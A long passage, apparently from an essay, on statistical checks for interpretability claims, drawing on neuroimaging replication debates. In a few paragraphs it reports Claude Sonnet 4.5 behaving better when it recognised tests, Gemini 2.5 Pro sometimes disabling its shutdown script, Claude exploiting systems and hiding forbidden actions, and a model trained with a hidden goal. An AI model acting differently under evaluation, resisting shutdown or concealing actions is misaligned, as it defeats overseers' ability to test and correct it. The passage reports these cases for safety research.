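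In their reply to Spisak and colleagues' comment, Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) ran the same code on a larger and more varied group of children. Of 64 combinations of brain measure and trait, 31% replicated with 1,000 people in the training sample, 14% with 500 and none with 75. Spisak and colleagues had mostly chosen cognitive abilities, which are easier to predict than mental health, and scans from a single machine. Both results can be right, but the reply is the better guide for a researcher planning a study of depression.

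Not all brain imaging needs thousands of people. Marek and colleagues stress that 25 people can be enough to map how brains are typically organised. Studies that compare the same person in different states, or measure the effect of a treatment, tend to find much larger effects. Spisak and colleagues mention a model that predicts such states within a person. Researchers trained it on only 20 people, and it worked well on more than 600 others from 20 studies.

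Better study design can also reduce the number of participants needed. In *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (2024), Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues compared ways of choosing participants for a study of age and brain volume. They needed fewer than 100 people for 80% replicability when they drew mostly the youngest and oldest people from the UK Biobank, and about 200 when they drew mostly people near the middle of the age range. Age has an unusually strong link with brain volume, so studies of most traits would need many more participants before any such reduction.

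Researchers can also scan each person for longer. In *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (Ooi, Orban and colleagues, 2025), 14-minute scans of 200 people gave a correlation of 0.33 between predicted and actual cognitive scores. Increasing the sample to 700 people raised it to 0.45, while extending the scans to 58 minutes instead raised it to 0.40. But each new person costs money to recruit, and reaching the same accuracy was on average 22% cheaper with 30-minute scans than with 10-minute ones.

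Sample sizes in ordinary neuroimaging studies have grown little. The median was 28.5 people in papers from 2015 and 33 in Yeung's papers from 2017, three-quarters of which had 50 people or fewer. In September 2021, the median for datasets on OpenNeuro was 23. Small samples may suit many of these studies, but researchers still use them for questions that need far more data. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, from April 2026, reports trouble replicating a link between personality and brain connections. The researchers don't conclude that there is no link, and they cite Marek and colleagues, who say that finding one reliably takes thousands of people.

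Scanning costs about $1,000 an hour, so few laboratories could collect such a sample themselves. Consortia collected the large datasets, and smaller teams can now use them without paying for scans, but they can study only what the consortia chose to measure. Spisak and colleagues point out that large projects have tended to use well-tested tasks rather than new ones and have seldom studied rare groups of people, so requiring every study to have thousands of participants would make some questions very hard to investigate.

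## Checks proposed for interpretability claims

Many checks that neuroscientists could barely afford cost very little on a small open model. Brain scans are expensive, and no two scans of the same person are alike, but an interpretability researcher can run a model on the same prompt a thousand times, change one component and keep everything else fixed, or replace the weights with random numbers.

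This advantage has limits. People outside the company that owns a closed model can't switch off its components. Some checks still take a lot of compute, such as training a new SAE for every random network. When runs take little compute, it is also easier to keep searching until something passes.

### Whether a circuit needs all its parts

Shi and colleagues proposed formal tests for circuits in their 2024 paper "Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs". One property that such tests can examine is minimality, which means that a circuit has no unnecessary parts. Lan and colleagues write the condition as

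F(C without k) > F(C), for every component k in the circuit C

where F measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's. They point out that patching scores don't establish this. Every component of a circuit can have a large effect when a researcher patches it, even if the circuit could do without some of them.

Removing a useless component will still change F slightly on a limited set of prompts, and the change will be in the right direction about half the time. A statistical test therefore needs a baseline, such as the changes from removing components known to play no part in the task.

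Large circuits are less likely to pass a check that tests whether every component is necessary, because each component has to pass. Suppose the test detects a necessary component 80% of the time and its errors are independent. A circuit of three necessary attention heads would pass with a probability of 0.8³, or 51%, and a circuit of 13 with a probability of 0.8¹³, or about 5%. To give the larger circuit an 80% chance, the test would have to detect each head 98% of the time. Interpretability researchers can reach that rate by running more prompts, which is easier than recruiting the many extra volunteers a neuroscience study would need.

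The test can give the wrong result when one component can compensate for the loss of another. In the two-pathway model, a circuit containing both pathways would fail, while a circuit containing only one would pass. A circuit that passes has no redundant components, but it may still leave out part of the mechanism.

### Fake features as a control

Someone who searches an SAE for features related to a topic has to judge how many of the matches arose by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, estimates this by giving every real feature a fake partner, called a knockoff. The knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but it has no connection of its own with the topic. A regression then predicts the topic from the real and fake features together, and each pair receives a score:

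W = |weight of the real feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a feature has nothing to do with the topic, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. For a cut-off t, the estimated share of false findings is

(1 + number of pairs with W ≤ −t) / (number of pairs with W ≥ t)

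If 40 pairs score above the cut-off and 3 score below its negative, the estimated false discovery rate is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%. The researcher uses the lowest cut-off that keeps the estimate within the chosen limit.

Enkhbayar tried this on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 features. With a limit of 10%, the method selected 129. Enkhbayar concluded that about 25% of highly active features carry information about sentiment and the other 75% do not.

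The evidence that the selected 25% of features carry information is stronger than the evidence that the other 75% don't. The method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so some of the 383 rejected features may carry weaker information. The regression can also split the weight between two features that carry the same information, so that neither stands out. The result doesn't extend to the 32,256 less active features, which Enkhbayar left out because the method needs more examples than features.

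Even the 25% depends on how realistic the knockoffs are. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell curve, whereas many SAE features are exactly zero on most inputs, and this mismatch could make the estimate wrong. The published list also comes from a single random set of knockoffs. A user could repeat the procedure with 20 sets and see which features keep appearing.

As with probes, a selected feature may contain information that the model doesn't use, and a random network would probably have such features too. Enkhbayar accepts that the method shows association rather than cause, and suggests combining it with interventions. The code is free and works with SAELens, a widely used library for SAEs, so a lone user with a small model mainly needs labelled examples.

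### Looking at the results early

A user who tests a circuit can check the results as they come in and stop when they look convincing. Suppose the user runs an ordinary significance test after every 100 prompts, up to 1,000, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. If there is no real effect, the chance of a false positive is about 19% instead of 5%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts a statistical method that remains valid however often the analyst looks. It works like a series of bets. Suppose an analyst wants to show that a simplified model agrees with the original on more than 90% of tests. The analyst starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the 90% figure, so that each agreement raises the balance by 5% and each disagreement cuts it by 45%. If the true rate is exactly 90%, the gains and losses cancel out on average:

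0.9 × 5% − 0.1 × 45% = 0

If the true agreement rate is exactly 90%, the game is fair, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20, even for an analyst who checks the balance after every bet. If the true rate is lower, the chance is smaller. An analyst who reaches $20 can therefore stop and claim more than 90% agreement, with at most a 5% risk of error.

With no disagreements, this takes 62 tests, because 1.05⁶² is just over 20. It takes about 12 agreements to offset each disagreement. Asiaee's version, which adjusts the size of the bets as the results come in, needed 64 tests to confirm that an exact copy of a network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time. A simpler method, which ignores how consistent the results are, needed 889.

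Correcting for multiple comparisons requires relatively little extra data per test. An analyst who tests all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small can apply a Bonferroni correction by raising the betting target for each head from $20 to $2,880 (144 × $20). Reaching the higher target takes 164 agreements in a row instead of 62.

Asiaee also applied the method to circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The measure was recovery, the share of the normal behaviour that returns when the analyst runs a corrupted prompt but restores the circuit's original activations:

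recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (normal score − corrupted score)

If the model's preference for the right name is 4 on the normal prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 3 after patching, then patching has restored 4 of the 5 points lost, so recovery is 80%. Asiaee counts anything above 100% as 100%.

| Circuit | Average recovery | Tests needed to show at least 90% | Tests needed to show at least 95% |
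|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 96.4% | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 95.9% | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 heads | 97.0% | 104 | 413 |
| 11 heads | 97.1% | 104 | 369 |
| 13 heads | 97.2% | 102 | 357 |

A model as small as GPT-2 can run a hundred short prompts in seconds, so a lone user has little reason to skip this check. But the table also shows that a circuit can score well while explaining little about how the model chose the name. The three heads in the smallest circuit copy the chosen name into the model's output, so restoring them produces high recovery by nearly supplying the answer. The method still gives this circuit nearly the same certificate as the one with 13 heads.

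The certificate also depends on how severe the tests are. In another experiment, Asiaee simplified a network that reads handwritten digits, keeping only 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped some of these units' values with those from a different image and compared the simplified network with the original. The two agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. The same explanation can therefore pass or fail a 90% standard depending on the test, so Asiaee requires researchers to state which prompts and interventions their score covers.

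Analysts can also run more tests where they expect failures, as long as they give those tests less weight in the average. If an intervention should make up 1% of the tests but the analyst makes it 10%, each of its results gets a weight of one-tenth. This didn't save any work in Asiaee's trials, where confirming a borderline explanation took a median of 3,800 tests with this method and 1,217 with ordinary random sampling.

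### Assumptions that papers leave out

Asiaee says that a precise score cannot show whether an explanation captures the model's causal structure. Showing this requires assumptions, for example that patching a component doesn't activate a normally silent pathway. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call these identification assumptions and check whether ten well-known interpretability papers stated them.

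One person read each paper and coded it using written rules. Two of the abstracts made explicit causal claims without giving a basis for them, and the other eight only implied causal claims. The table shows the other results.

| What the coder looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A section listing the identification assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could have shown an assumption to be false | 0 | 3 | 7 |
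| A clear distinction between a good score and evidence of a cause | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Both papers that made the distinction were about the failures of such scores. One was Makelov, Lange and Nanda's study of misleading patches.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and say that the results don't show how common the problem is in the wider literature. A single coder can also make mistakes. Lin and Liu write, for instance, that Bricken and colleagues studied GPT-2, when they actually studied a single-layer transformer. The requirement for a separate section is also strict, since a paper can explain its assumptions clearly without giving them a heading.

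Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and report that none contained a section on identification assumptions. This adds very little evidence, because the coders saw only the title, the abstract and basic details such as the venue, which don't reveal what sections a paper contains. The coders also disagreed a good deal about what counted as partial disclosure (Cohen's kappa 0.26). The number of papers that treated a good score as evidence of a cause was between 19 and 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

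The case for disclosure holds without these counts. Lin and Liu report that Leask and colleagues (2025) found about a third of the features in a large SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This casts doubt on any claim that SAE features are the model's basic units. If earlier papers had stated that they assumed this, readers would have known at once which conclusions to reconsider.

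Lin and Liu want researchers who make a causal claim to say so in the abstract, list their assumptions, test or question each one, and explain what would change if it were false. For the indirect-object circuit, the list would include the assumption that the circuit contains every pathway the model uses for the task. Writing the list takes a lone user no computing time. Lin and Liu accept that the list could become boilerplate, and experience with reporting checklists in neuroimaging suggests that many researchers would fill it in only partly.

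### Review that continues after publication

Researchers often find problems with a claim after publication and report them in a forum post or private message that few people see. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post failed replications, negative results and unfinished experiments, and anyone could comment on them or continue the work. The platform would also list proposed guidelines, with the evidence for and against each.

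The platform would also record what each claim depends on. Suppose claims in several papers depend on a certain patching method being safe. If someone showed that it was not, the platform would mark those claims as doubtful and alert the people following them. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could trace these connections and rerun code, with people checking the results.

This would help with selective reporting, since a user could publish nine failed attempts without turning them into a paper. But nobody has tested it, and Lan and colleagues say the platform has no users yet. They also recognise that checking other people's work earns researchers little prestige, so they propose giving reviewers public profiles and credit for small contributions, as programmers have on GitHub. A lone user would mainly have to put in time, and would get little in return until many others had joined.

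### Networks with known answers

None of these checks can show how often a method gives a false explanation, because nobody knows the true explanation of a language model's behaviour. Researchers can measure this by building a known explanation into a network or dataset. Korznikov and colleagues did this with artificial activations, and Khan and colleagues with 84 small transformers. SynthSAEBench uses synthetic data to test SAEs in the same way. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is a broader set of shared tasks for methods that locate circuits and variables.

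Estimating a low error rate this way takes many networks. A method that makes no false claims about 84 networks could still have an error rate as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 networks without a mistake. A program can generate many small networks, and an AI agent can't rely on remembering published answers for new ones. Some of the networks should lack the kind of mechanism the method looks for, so that the benchmark also measures false alarms.

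The main weakness is that a method may work on a simple network and fail on a large language model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team argue that toy models, and even GPT-2 small, are so artificial that researchers may study quirks that don't generalise. This objection also applies to the statistical checks, because Enkhbayar used a model with 70 million parameters, and Asiaee used GPT-2 small and a digit classifier.

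In a more realistic version, researchers hide the answer in a large model. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged other researchers to discover it. This tests whether a method can find something true about a full-sized model, but each case takes far more work to prepare than a small network.

### Judging methods by what they achieve

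Nanda and colleagues propose judging a method mainly by whether it helps with a specific task that matters for safety. They used to aim for a nearly complete account of how a network works. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately the SAEs rebuilt activations with few features, but later felt they had learned little from these scores. They learned more from practical tasks, partly because the results were disappointing. For example, they had expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not.

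Their main example of success comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction representing awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. Interpretability had exposed behaviour that the ordinary tests missed, although SAEs did no better here than a simpler way of finding the direction.

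Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar shift. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less.

Testing whether an explanation is useful in practice can expose false ones, because a wrong account of a model will often fail in use. But a useful result can still mislead if researchers have nothing to compare it with. The rise from 0% to 8% is good evidence of hidden misalignment only if subtracting unrelated directions of the same strength leaves the rate close to zero. Otherwise, the model might misbehave after any disturbance of that size. SAEs with random parts also matched fully trained ones on several practical tasks,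 so success on those tasks doesn't show that training found the right features.

Nanda and colleagues agree that baselines are essential, and recommend trying the simplest method first. In one of their studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and found confusion over conflicting instructions to finish its task and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always allowed it. A researcher who had begun by searching for features might have found one labelled "self-preservation" and reported a much more alarming explanation.

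They also warn against relying too much on one task. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do well on a benchmark but miss deliberate deception. Lan and colleagues make a similar point about steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations. Anyone who claims that a method "steers well" has to define what that means and test the method in conditions like those where people will use it.

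Another criticism of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is that it demands too much usefulness. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that interpretability methods require extra resources but must compete with methods that ignore a model's internals. Researchers would then keep the methods that improve a score, which may not be the ones that lead to understanding. This is a reasonable worry about which research gets done, but it doesn't make an untested explanation more reliable.

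Some safety work has no score to improve. Lindsey describes investigations of incidents in which Claude exploited real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. An explanation of one past event can be persuasive and useful for writing the incident report, but still be wrong. Investigators can check it by changing the supposed cause, rerunning the model and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

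### Leaving room for exploration

Some researchers fear that all these requirements would prevent discoveries. In a reply to Nanda and colleagues, one reader imagined Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of their theories before developing them. Lan and colleagues consider a similar objection, that standards could stifle new ideas, and respond that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision.

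The objection is strongest in the early stages of a project. A researcher who has to correct for every feature they glance at will look at fewer features and may miss a surprising one. Nanda and colleagues suggest exploring freely for a fixed period, with a target of about two weeks, and only then looking for a task that can test the idea. They report that Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores even more freely and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check.

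Most of the checking can therefore wait until someone presents the result as a fact about the model. Until then, it is enough to label the result clearly as preliminary. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers. In the introduction, they ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. But the tool has an interactive demo on Neuronpedia, where someone can produce and share a result without seeing that warning.

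### What the tools could run by default

None of the main public tools appears to run these checks automatically. Enkhbayar and Asiaee published their code separately, so a user has to know about it, install it and prepare the data. Neuronpedia's graph page lets users intervene on features, but they have to choose the intervention and decide what to compare it with. In neuroimaging, many researchers kept their software's default threshold, and users of interpretability tools may well keep the defaults too.

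Some checks would be easy to build into interpretability tools. When a user suppresses the Texas features in the Dallas graph, the software could also suppress 19 random groups of equally active features. If none of them lowered the probability of "Austin" as much, the p-value would be 1/20, or 0.05, by the formula Méloux and colleagues use for random networks. The check would take 19 more runs of a short prompt. That result would show that the effect was specific to the chosen features, but not that "Texas" was the right label for them.

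The software could also count how many prompts, groupings and strengths the user had tried, and attach the number to the shared graph. Readers could then tell a result found on the first attempt from one found on the fortieth. Users could get around the count by opening a new account or running the code themselves, so it would do more to prevent honest mistakes than deliberate cheating.
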